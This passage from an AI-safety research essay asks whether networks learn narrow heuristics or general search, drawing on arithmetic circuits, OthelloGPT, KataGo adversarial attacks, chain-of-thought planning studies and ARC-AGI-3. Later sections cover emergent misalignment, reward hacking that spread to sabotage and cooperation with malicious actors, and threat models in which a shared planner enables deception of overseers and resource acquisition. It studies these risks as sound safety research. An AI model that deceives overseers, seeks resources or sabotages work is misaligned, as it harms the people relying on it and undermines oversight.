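The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to important neurons vary periodically with $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. If a neuron's input has a period of 10 and peaks at sums ending in 5, Nikankin's group would class the neuron as a rule for sums ending in 5. An input with a period of 100 would produce something like a rule for a range of values. "Heuristic" may therefore describe the individual neurons in a circuit, and "algorithm" the representation those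 same neurons share.

The two accounts still imply different patterns of error. A true rotation procedure should work equally well for every pair of numbers, while a collection of narrow rules should do worse on some pairs than others. GPT-J gets 80.5% of these sums right and Pythia 77.2%, which looks more like narrow rules built on a good shared representation of numbers, though Llama 3.1 8B gets 98.0%. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies a different numerical task, also allows that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

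### Do stronger models replace rules with procedures?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses small networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. These networks switched from memorizing separate examples to using a single circuit that also handles sums missing from the training data.

Nikankin and colleagues saw no such switch in Pythia 6.9B. They examined checkpoints from step 23,000, when the model first became good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The model's rules built up gradually, and at each checkpoint the ones that lasted to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution.

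The way a model splits numbers into tokens seems to affect what it learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on addition develop circular representations when an answer spans several tokens, which requires the model to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000. When the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the training algorithm affects which representations emerge. Nikankin's group and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied single-token numbers, the case in which training puts the least pressure on a model to find a general procedure.

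*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found more structure. Across a wide range of models, including ones that split numbers differently, separate groups of neurons produce the digits in different positions. This is part of the schoolbook method, which also requires carrying. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026) reports that nobody has found a representation in these circuits that can be altered to change a digit, update the carry correctly and leave the rest of the computation intact. It also cites strong evidence that carries are difficult even for frontier reasoning models.

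Reinforcement learning might push models towards general procedures, but the evidence is thin. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a short period of training mostly taught a model to format its answers. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The paper does not show whether the model replaced any narrow rules with a general procedure.

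None of these studies traces arithmetic inside a current frontier model, and even such a trace would not settle how the model plans. A sum has one right answer and requires no comparison of alternatives, so a perfect carrying circuit would fail test 3 just as a bag of rules would. A model could also add by rules and still search when it chooses a route.

### Othello, one square at a time

In the board game Othello, placing a piece flips every line of enemy pieces trapped between it and another of the player's pieces. OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. Researchers trained it on sequences of random legal moves to predict which moves could legally come next, and never showed it a board. Simple probes can still read from its activations whether each square is empty or holds the current player's or the opponent's piece. Editing that information in the activations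 changes the predicted moves to match the edited board. These results made OthelloGPT a popular example of a network that learns a model of its world from sequences alone.

A 2024 investigation of how the network works out the state of the board found many rules tied to particular squares. One neuron activates when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already pieces on B4 and C4, and it pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". The rule does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. Because it ignores who owns the pieces on B4 and C4, it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it.

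Other neurons detect arrangements that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons in just three of the later layers detected 75.2% of them almost perfectly. Ablating such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. The effect is small, as one would expect if several rules support each move. In the final layer, similar neurons mostly suppress moves, perhaps to even out the probabilities of the legal ones.

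The researchers' best guess was that the network is a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains a concise algorithm. Its top choice is illegal only about 0.01% of the time.

OthelloGPT's architecture may explain why it learned a large set of approximate rules. A person updates the board after each move, starting from the previous position. OthelloGPT finishes computing a position only in its later layers, and its early layers can't use that result when they process the next move. It therefore has to reconstruct many rounds of flips from the move list in a few layers, and approximate rules may be close to the best it can do. This supports Vendrov's argument that fixed depth works against procedures that would be short to write down, but it is less informative about recurrent networks or models that can write out intermediate results.

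### Good orbits without gravity

A network can also predict its training data almost perfectly without learning the law that produced it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then fine-tuned the model to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, so it is easy to calculate from the masses and the distance. The model predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that described its answers, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities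 recovered the correct law every time.

Their more general test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a model generalizes from a few examples of a new task. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model on a small set of labelled games. They then checked whether it gave the same label to games that end in the same board, and often gave different labels to games that end in different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 on the first measure and 0.624 on the second. An identical network without that training scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning to predict Othello moves had not made the model more inclined to use the board when learning a new task.

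The models seemed to group boards by which moves are legal next. When one model had to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Grouping boards this way is enough for the original task, but not for a new task that depends on the exact board.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the orbit result to how Vafa's group encoded the planets' positions. The group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. Without an accurate representation of space, a model can't compute distances or the gravitational forces that depend on them.

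They trained new models on simplified orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. These models predicted well, but those that could see 100 past positions did so without calculating forces. Probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from these models almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. This suggests that the models fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it, much as Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them with forces.

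Force became just as readable ($R^2$ of about 0.999) when Liu and colleagues let the model see only the last two positions. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method, which for a short time step $\Delta t$ is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lVert\vec r_t\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun.

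Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not test whether the models use these quantities. If they do, "a bag of narrow rules" is the wrong description of the retrained models. Fitting an ellipse is a compact method that works for every solar system in the training data. It also predicted better than the force-based method because it is less sensitive to noise, so training would not have favored a switch. But it would fail for a planet that passes close to a second star, where the path is no longer an ellipse. A network that fails outside its training distribution may therefore have learned a general method of limited scope rather than many narrow rules.

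### Rings on the Go board

The most dramatic failures come from Go, in which players place stones on a grid and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself.

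An adversarial program beats the superhuman Go program KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then capturing the whole ring. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. Human amateurs can easily beat the attacker, so it does not win by playing Go well. The attack also works on other superhuman programs, and human experts have learned to carry it out.

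KataGo's developer suggested that the network uses a local method to judge whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. If so, changing the architecture or training on examples of rings might help. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate (positions KataGo examines per move) |
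|---|---|---|
| Practice from known attack positions, December 2023 version | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones; no ring | 91% (512) |
| Practice from known attack positions, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A ring around a very small group | 42% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A long ring, from a separately trained attacker | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
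| A transformer instead of a convolutional network | A ring on a crowded board | 78% (65,536) |

Each retrained program learned to beat the attacks it had practised against, but then lost to variations that people find nearly identical and no harder to stop. One would expect this if training had added rules for particular shapes without teaching the network what makes any ring vulnerable. The transformer failed too, so convolution is not the cause. The cause could be training a program against itself, or something about deep learning more generally.

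But this evidence comes from KataGo's behaviour. Wang's and Tseng's groups did not identify the rules inside the network, and a general procedure with one faulty step could also fail on every ring. The OthelloGPT neurons are better evidence of what narrow rules look like inside a network, although OthelloGPT hardly ever makes a mistake.

KataGo's failures also show that adding search does not remove the weaknesses of the heuristics it relies on. The search uses the network to suggest moves and evaluate the resulting positions. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search tends to miss the danger until it reaches the capture. Extra search still helps, as the fall from 81% to 4% shows. It also helped with the winning moves that Leela's final layers override.

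## Reasoning in writing and the breadth of frontier models' behaviour

KataGo's developers wrote its search program by hand, but a language model can search without one by using a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. There it can name an option, test it, reject it and try another. Each forward pass can use the text that earlier passes produced, so the text works as a memory for an unfinished search.

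Suppose a language model drives the delivery robot, and one forward pass can only look up where a single turn leads. To find the pharmacy, the model writes that left-left-left ends at the school, which is the wrong address. It then goes back to the second junction and writes that left-right-left ends at the pharmacy. Although no single pass compared two routes, the network and its text together generated candidate routes and checked them against a goal, so the whole system searched.

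A model that can propose and check steps in many fields could apply the same procedure to any goal given in its prompt, so written reasoning is the most plausible place to find general-purpose search. Writing also helps models get around the limited depth of a forward pass. Models that could trace only a few steps of a star graph without writing traced twenty when they wrote out the steps.

However, text that looks like a search may not be what produces the answer. A model could compute its answer first and then write reasoning that leads to it, or it could list options and select one in a way the text doesn't reflect.

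### How far ahead the activations run

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models already have the answer when they start writing. At each point in a chain of thought, they used probes to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. They did this on 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning.

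In one task, Parity, the models had to determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. They did little better than guessing when they had to answer immediately, but they could solve it by counting in writing. In the smaller model, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 after the model had processed the second-to-last digit, and 0.97 after the last. The whole sequence was in the prompt, so with one digit left the model needed to look only one step ahead, but there is no sign that it did.

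The result was the same on a task where the model had to say whether two nodes lay on the same loop. The probe could not predict the answer until the model had written out a complete path or loop.

On questions about common sense or general knowledge, the probes could often predict the answer within the first few tokens. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the reasoning, so they look more like a first impression than the result of a hidden plan. The probes also predicted the length of the reasoning poorly, except on tasks where longer inputs led to longer reasoning.

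The models' behaviour supports the probe's result, because they could not do Parity without the written steps. On tasks like this, the computation happens in the text. The result may not hold for current frontier models, which are much stronger than the two tested.

### Deep lines that do not affect the move

Parity has only one correct procedure, so it can't show whether a model uses written reasoning to choose between options. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in four-in-a-row, a game in which two players place pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board and try to line up four. They ran a tournament of 27 models and analysed 9,696 chains of thought from the 14 whose full reasoning they could read.

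The researchers used GPT-5 to turn each chain of thought into a tree. The first level holds the moves the model considered, the next holds the replies it expected from its opponent, and so on. The trees were shallow, with models looking between 1.00 and 3.48 moves ahead on average, counting each player's turn as one move. Earlier research estimated that people look four to six moves ahead in the same game, but it inferred this from their choices, so the comparison is rough. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Looking further ahead made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for the number of first moves considered.

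To find out how the models used their trees, Chen and colleagues tried to predict their moves with a simple formula. It scores a board $s$ by counting features such as three pieces in a row, which gives $h(s)$. If the opponent moves next, the value of the board is

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\min_{s'}V(s'),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the boards that the opponent's replies would produce. The number $\gamma$ sets how much the deeper levels count. Suppose move A leads to a board that scores 5, but the opponent's replies lead to boards worth 1 and 4. Move B leads to a board that scores 3, with replies worth 2 and 3. A player with $\gamma=0$ judges only the immediate boards and chooses A. A player with $\gamma=1$ expects the worst reply and chooses B, because 2 is better than 1.

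The best value of $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model that could be fit. When the short-sighted rule and the full tree predicted different moves, only the short-sighted rule was right on 1,236 turns, and only the full tree was right on 512. The models wrote out replies and counter-replies, but then chose as if they had looked only at the board after their own move.

Chen and colleagues then deleted paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again.

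| Paragraphs deleted | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The final decision and everything about the most-discussed rejected move | 0.0–1.2% |
| The final decision and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 2.5–4.5% |

The written reasoning therefore influences the move. The last row is weaker evidence that deep analysis has no effect, because the remaining paragraphs might contain conclusions drawn from that analysis. If a model works through three replies and then writes that a move is safe, deleting the analysis of the replies leaves the conclusion in the text. The fitted formula avoids this problem, but it assumes a particular way of scoring boards. Together, the two results are good evidence that these models mostly act on shallow evaluations.

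This still counts as search under the definition used here, since the models name several moves and appear to pick one on its merits. It falls short of planning, which requires judging a sequence of actions by where it leads. Chen and colleagues suggest that the short-sightedness may be sensible, because a model that often mispredicts later boards does better to ignore them. They studied only one game, and they could not include models such as GPT-5 as players in this analysis because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

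### What reinforcement learning changed in tic-tac-toe

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which might teach them to look ahead. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) to write some reasoning and then play tic-tac-toe. The rewards favoured legal moves, the right format and, in some runs, the best move. The trained models chose the best move 27–76% of the time, compared with 0.4–8.0% for untrained models that had to use the same format.

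The models' skill depended heavily on how the prompt presented the board. The best model got 73% right when the board was described in sentences but only 44% when it was drawn in text characters. Rotating or reflecting a board does not change the game, yet the models picked matching moves on such boards only a little over half the time. They did no better on the boards they had trained on than on new ones.

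Nagar and Tan then used probes to examine the activations. Even before training, the probes detected perfectly whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They were less accurate at detecting strategic situations, such as a threat that the player must block, and training did not improve this. Training did make the stage of the game a much more prominent feature in the middle layers. Nagar and Tan conclude that training made the models better at using information already in the prompt, without giving them new strategic concepts.

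That conclusion may be too strong. Nagar and Tan read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they would have missed concepts that appear only while it writes. They also copied activations between pairs of boards with different best moves. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs. But a model is likely to have nearly finished choosing by that layer, so the test shows where the choice is stored but little about how the model made it. The study is better evidence that reinforcement learning can produce brittle skill in small models than that written reasoning does nothing.

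### Unfamiliar games without instructions

Outside researchers can't run most of these experiments on the strongest models, so the evidence comes mainly from what those models can do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks, released the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player isn't told the rules or the aim and has to discover both by acting.

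According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers wanted each game to need its own solution. They checked for overlap and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. In the toy model by Hubinger's group, run-time search is most useful under a similar condition, when every situation needs a different policy.

The score rewards efficiency. If a typical good human player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI scores

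$$\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, so taking twice as many actions earns only 25%. Later levels count for more. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Matching people on only the first of five levels in every game would have earned about 6.7%.

The benchmark's designers argued that reasoning models could automate only fields that the models knew well and where their answers could be checked during training. This view resembles the context-bound account, except that a way of reasoning, rather than a rule for an answer, stays tied to a context. Scores soon rose sharply. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's system. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It scored 70.3%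 on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations instead of losing them. The Decoder reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% when the test discarded its reasoning after each action. The network's weights are the same in both setups, so the gap between their results shows that much of the success depends on information passed from one step to the next.

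Much of the adapted setup's benefit may come from remembering what earlier actions revealed about the game, rather than from search or long deliberation before each move. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapted setup and 35.2% on the standard one.

Some of Astra's notes were clearly plans. In one game, it listed, in order, which parts to extend, retract and shorten. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards and patrols, then added programs to model combat and the patrols' movements. It also compared its predictions with what happened. Astra used a more general ability to build this game-specific search.

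It is less certain how unfamiliar the games were to models released after March, because a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games. Something like this seems to have happened with the previous two benchmarks in the series, since Gemini 3 used their standard numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. The foundation scores models on hidden games that differ from the public ones, so memorised solutions would not help, but general practice at exploring grid games might.

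### Problems that nobody had solved

This concern applies less to open mathematical problems, because no training set contained the solutions. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from 2026. One is OpenAI's formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. The other is a reported formalization, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which has consequences for the distribution of prime numbers.

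We can also learn little about a single network from a result like the Navier–Stokes work. About 10,000 AI agents produced it in 88 hours, or roughly a hundred years of agent time, according to Live Science (September 2026) in "Why would you ruin your career?". Many agents could try different approaches, and a proof checker could reject faulty arguments. The whole system could therefore search very widely even if each forward pass only made an educated guess about the next step.

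### What broad success rules out

A model made only of context-bound rules should do badly on a game with new mechanics or a theorem that nobody has proved. Frontier models now succeed at both, which is strong evidence against the simplest version of the heuristic view. These models can recombine what they have learned in ways that training did not directly reward.

But several designs could produce this success. One network might contain a planner that takes goals from any field. Another might have separate, fairly broad skills for geometry, algebra and grid games, along with a general habit of writing down ideas and checking them. A third might write a suitable search program whenever it can run code. All three could get the same score, but only the first would contain a shared planner inside a forward pass.

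To tell them apart, researchers would need ablation tests across fields, like the one suggested for star graphs. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, is impressed that the model builds symbolic models of its environment, but complains that outsiders know little about how it works or how robust this ability is.

The other scores in ARC Prize's table are a reason to be cautious about assuming a single general ability. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of static puzzles, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, though both benchmarks are meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar tasks. The test setup may explain part of the difference, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model that does well on one kind of unfamiliar task can still do poorly on another.

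### Failures on easy questions

The same models that prove theorems still make mistakes on questions most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 such questions, in groups of four close variants. In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

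The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The best of them reached 92.4% on this stricter measure. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general.

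The top five models succeeded on every group of variants in at least one try, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably. Missing rules do not quite explain this pattern, because a model that lacked the rule for some type of question would fail that type every time.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. A model with an excellent general planner would still miscount the mugs if it misread the picture. These failures are therefore good evidence that frontier models' abilities are uneven, but weak evidence about whether the models search. Perceptual errors still limit what a search can achieve, because a plan based on a wrong description of the situation will often fail.

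### When narrow training spreads

Emergent misalignment shows more directly whether what a model learns in one context stays there. In this phenomenon, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task then behaves badly in unrelated ones. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect by accident, as *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) recounts.

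A strictly context-bound influence would have affected only code. The effect is instead robust across model families and sizes, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), and occurs even when fine-tuning can make only a very simple change called a rank-1 adapter. If $x$ is the input to the changed part of the network, such an adapter adds

$$(v\cdot x)\,u$$

to its output, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors learned in fine-tuning. The change always pushes in the same direction, $u$, and is larger when the input resembles $v$. If $v$ matches something that is present in nearly every conversation, the push will affect nearly every conversation too.

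One explanation is that the model learns a persona. Training on insecure code could strengthen a general tendency to act like a malicious character, which then appears in other contexts. Researchers found support for this by comparing a model's activations when it was told to be evil with those when it was told to be kind. Narrow fine-tuning shifted the model broadly along the direction between the two. Other work suggests that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

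However, the misalignment does not spread evenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the original model's activations on particular questions could be used to predict how aligned its answers to them would be after fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations in partly similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions. This suggests that the new behaviour follows similarities the model had already learned. Shard theory could accommodate this, though the similarities are much broader than the subject of the training data.

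The cause is still disputed, and the effect is hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the measured amount of misalignment changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Models fine-tuned on different data can also be misaligned in qualitatively different ways.

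Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can widely change what a model tends to do. It does not show that the model has a planner that would serve a new goal equally well in every field, because a model can give malicious advice on many subjects without forming a plan or comparing options.

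## Whether a shared search would make many dangerous strategies available at once

Suppose a language model has learned one good procedure for making plans and uses it for everything. Training that improves its plans for fixing software might then also improve its plans for deceiving an overseer, although nobody trained it to deceive. The argument has four premises:

1. One search procedure serves many domains.
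2. The search accepts new goals, including goals that never came up in training.
3. It can draw on everything the model knows.
4. The model acts on the plans that the search returns.

The conclusion is that improving the search improves deception, resource acquisition and other dangerous strategies together. This also depends on the unstated premise that search quality is what limits these strategies. If a model already plans well but lacks laboratory skills, a better search won't help it much in a laboratory.

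*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) assumes that an AI would have a "general-purpose (i.e. retargetable) internal search process" and an internal concept for a suitable target, such as what its user intends. It proposes that researchers find the search and set its goal to that concept, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search. This would remove the risk that the mesa-objective differs from the one developers wanted, though they would still have to choose a good target. A shared search with a replaceable goal would let a bad goal use all of the model's planning ability, but it would also give developers one place to correct the goal, which a collection of separate heuristics lacks.

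Wentworth's post does not specify what the search would look like in a network's activations or how to find it. He also does not claim that a dangerous system must have one. He writes that a system without such a search might not be very dangerous, if dangerous intelligence requires one.

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI starts to generalise far beyond its training and masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, while the training that made it safe fails to carry over. He thinks this will happen because "good capabilities form something like an attractor well". Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so training keeps pushing models towards them. In his view, the AI's objective is "a free parameter" of this well, and nothing comparable pushes it towards what developers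 want.

This sounds like Wentworth's search with a replaceable goal, but Soares never says that the well is a search or any other component researchers could look for. He relies mainly on an analogy with evolution. Humans reached the Moon even though natural selection never rewarded rocket engineering. He does say that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model.

### An illustration with twenty steps

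Suppose, as an invented example, that a dangerous strategy takes 20 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and one failure ruins the strategy. The strategy then succeeds with probability $p^{20}$, so raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 increases its chance of success from about 12% to about 82%.

Now suppose there are ten such strategies. Each has an even chance of success once its $p$ reaches about 0.966. If all ten share the same $p$, they reach that point together, but if each has its own, they reach it at different times. For example, if their error rates initially range from 10% to 40% per step and halve every year, the first strategy gets there after about a year and a half and the last after about three and a half years.

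Strategies of the same length that share a per-step success rate $p$ reach an even chance of success at the same time, but sharing $p$ doesn't make the rise sudden. If the error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every year, a 20-step strategy's chance of success rises from 12% to 36%, 60% and 78% over three years. A sudden jump would require a sudden change in $p$. Strategies of different lengths reach an even chance at different times. A 10-step strategy does so when $p$ is 0.933, and a 40-step strategy only when $p$ is 0.983, about two years later at this rate.

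Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to show that small gains in accuracy per step let models complete much longer tasks. They note that the formula assumes constant accuracy and no correction of mistakes. In their experiments, accuracy fell as a task went on, partly because models that saw their own earlier errors made more of them. Models that reasoned in writing first did not have this problem.

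### Does one search serve every goal?

There is good evidence that a search can accept new goals within a domain. Path-finding transformers accept any node as a target, and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote towards a word that researchers had inserted. But we have no comparable evidence that one search serves many domains inside a forward pass. The search found in the Sokoban agent works only for pushing boxes onto targets, and nobody has found a planner in a language model that handles both poems and programs. These findings are weak evidence about frontier models, because nobody has published the cross-domain ablations that would reveal a shared search.

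In the comments beneath Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that changing the goal would be enough. A model can't examine $10^{100}$ plans with $10^{15}$ operations. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is generating good candidates. If the heuristics that generate them were trained for the old goal, a search given a new goal will choose among poor options.

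Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with heuristics specialised for winning. If the goal were to maximise its number of pawns instead, its estimates of who is winning would be of little use, and its stored endgame results would probably need recomputing.

Wentworth replied with the example of a colleague whose work over two years included resolving neighbours' complaints about a party, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He argued that nobody could have a specialised heuristic for each of these tasks, so people must have some search that takes new goals. But he also thought that most people "mostly just operate out of cache" and seldom use this search. Shah came to accept that such a design was plausible, in which a planner calls itself on subproblems and only the outermost goal is replaced.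 He still expected trained systems to be tuned to their domains and to use search only in a minor role.

The Stockfish objection applies to some dangerous strategies more than others. Wentworth suggests that heuristics for achieving subgoals useful for almost any goal could work whatever the final goal is. Money, access to computers and other people's cooperation are subgoals of this kind, and ordinary business tasks would train a model to obtain them. A model given a harmful goal could reuse that skill. Making a weapon that resembles nothing in its training would be harder, because the search would have few good heuristics to start from.

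### What the search has to know

A planner also needs knowledge of the domain it plans in. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities rose rapidly because of a change in how people passed on knowledge. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Other animals lose nearly all of this learning when they die. If human culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than through biological evolution. AI developers don't throw away most of what their systems learn, so Pope sees no comparable loss that a small improvement could recover.

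He argues that human history therefore gives no grounds for predicting "sudden jumps in generality" unless the training data broadens as well. He also expects an AI to have difficulty becoming competent in a new domain without gathering data from it.

The twenty-step example can include this bottleneck. Suppose each step needs both a sound plan, with probability $s$ shared by all domains, and correct domain knowledge, with probability $d$. The strategy then succeeds with probability $(sd)^{20}$. The table shows how this probability changes when the shared $s$ rises from 0.90 to 0.99.

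| Domain knowledge | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Good ($d=0.995$) | 11% | 74% |
| Poor ($d=0.90$) | 1.5% | 10% |

A single improvement in the shared search makes the first strategy likely to work but leaves the second likely to fail. Language models are trained on a lot of text about biology, law and computer security, so the knowledge they lack is probably mostly practical skills that few people write down and facts that require new experiments.

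Pope's argument is about data and the structure of training, and it doesn't settle what is inside the network. A model trained on data from every relevant domain could satisfy his condition and still use one search for all of them. He also allows for rapid progress, either because AIs speed up AI research or because they collect their own training data, but he rejects the inference from evolution.

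*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of Pope's account of evolution misleading. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor analogy but thinks Pope leaves out two things that culture needs besides transmission: selecting good ideas and building on them. People can often judge whether an idea makes sense before running an experiment, which lets them learn more from old data and choose better experiments. An AI with the same ability could get much further than the number of its new datasets would suggest.

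A shared search would benefit from this ability because it needs some way to evaluate its candidates. In mathematics, a proof checker can evaluate them. Recent mathematical results are therefore weaker evidence of how well models would judge plans in military strategy or business, where no such checker exists. Nor can a model verify in advance that a person will believe a lie. Byrnes expects AIs to acquire general judgement eventually, but he guesses that the transition will be spread over more than one training run.

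A network may also have relevant knowledge that its search can't access. For example, Leela's value head rated some rejected moves as better only after someone had played them.

### Plans that do not become actions

Leela's later layers overrode good moves that earlier layers had found, and the language models playing four-in-a-row wrote out replies that barely affected their choices. So better planning need not change behaviour. A language model might likewise find an effective way to deceive someone and then reject it because training strongly disposed it to be honest.

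This arrangement is safer only while the disposition lasts. The plans remain available if something weakens it, and in Leela a single steering direction recovered most of the rejected solutions. If a disposition were stopping a strong general planner from using ten dangerous strategies, removing it could make all ten usable at once, even if the model's planning had not improved. Earlier tests of the model's ordinary behaviour might not have revealed any of them.

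Soares predicts that safe dispositions will fail as capabilities spread, but the evidence from current models is more encouraging. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained at OpenAI on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits also improved in domains outside the training, and that the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. This is good evidence that a beneficial disposition need not be narrowly context-bound. It doesn't refute Soares, who wrote in advance that models would do well on such measures before the turn. He admitted that this makes his view inconveniently hard to test early.

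Harmful dispositions can spread too. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on their tasks also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious actors. When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, the cheating appeared consistently but the wider misalignment did not. How far a new goal would spread through a model is therefore a separate question from how well the model could plan for it.

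### Abilities that improve together without a shared search

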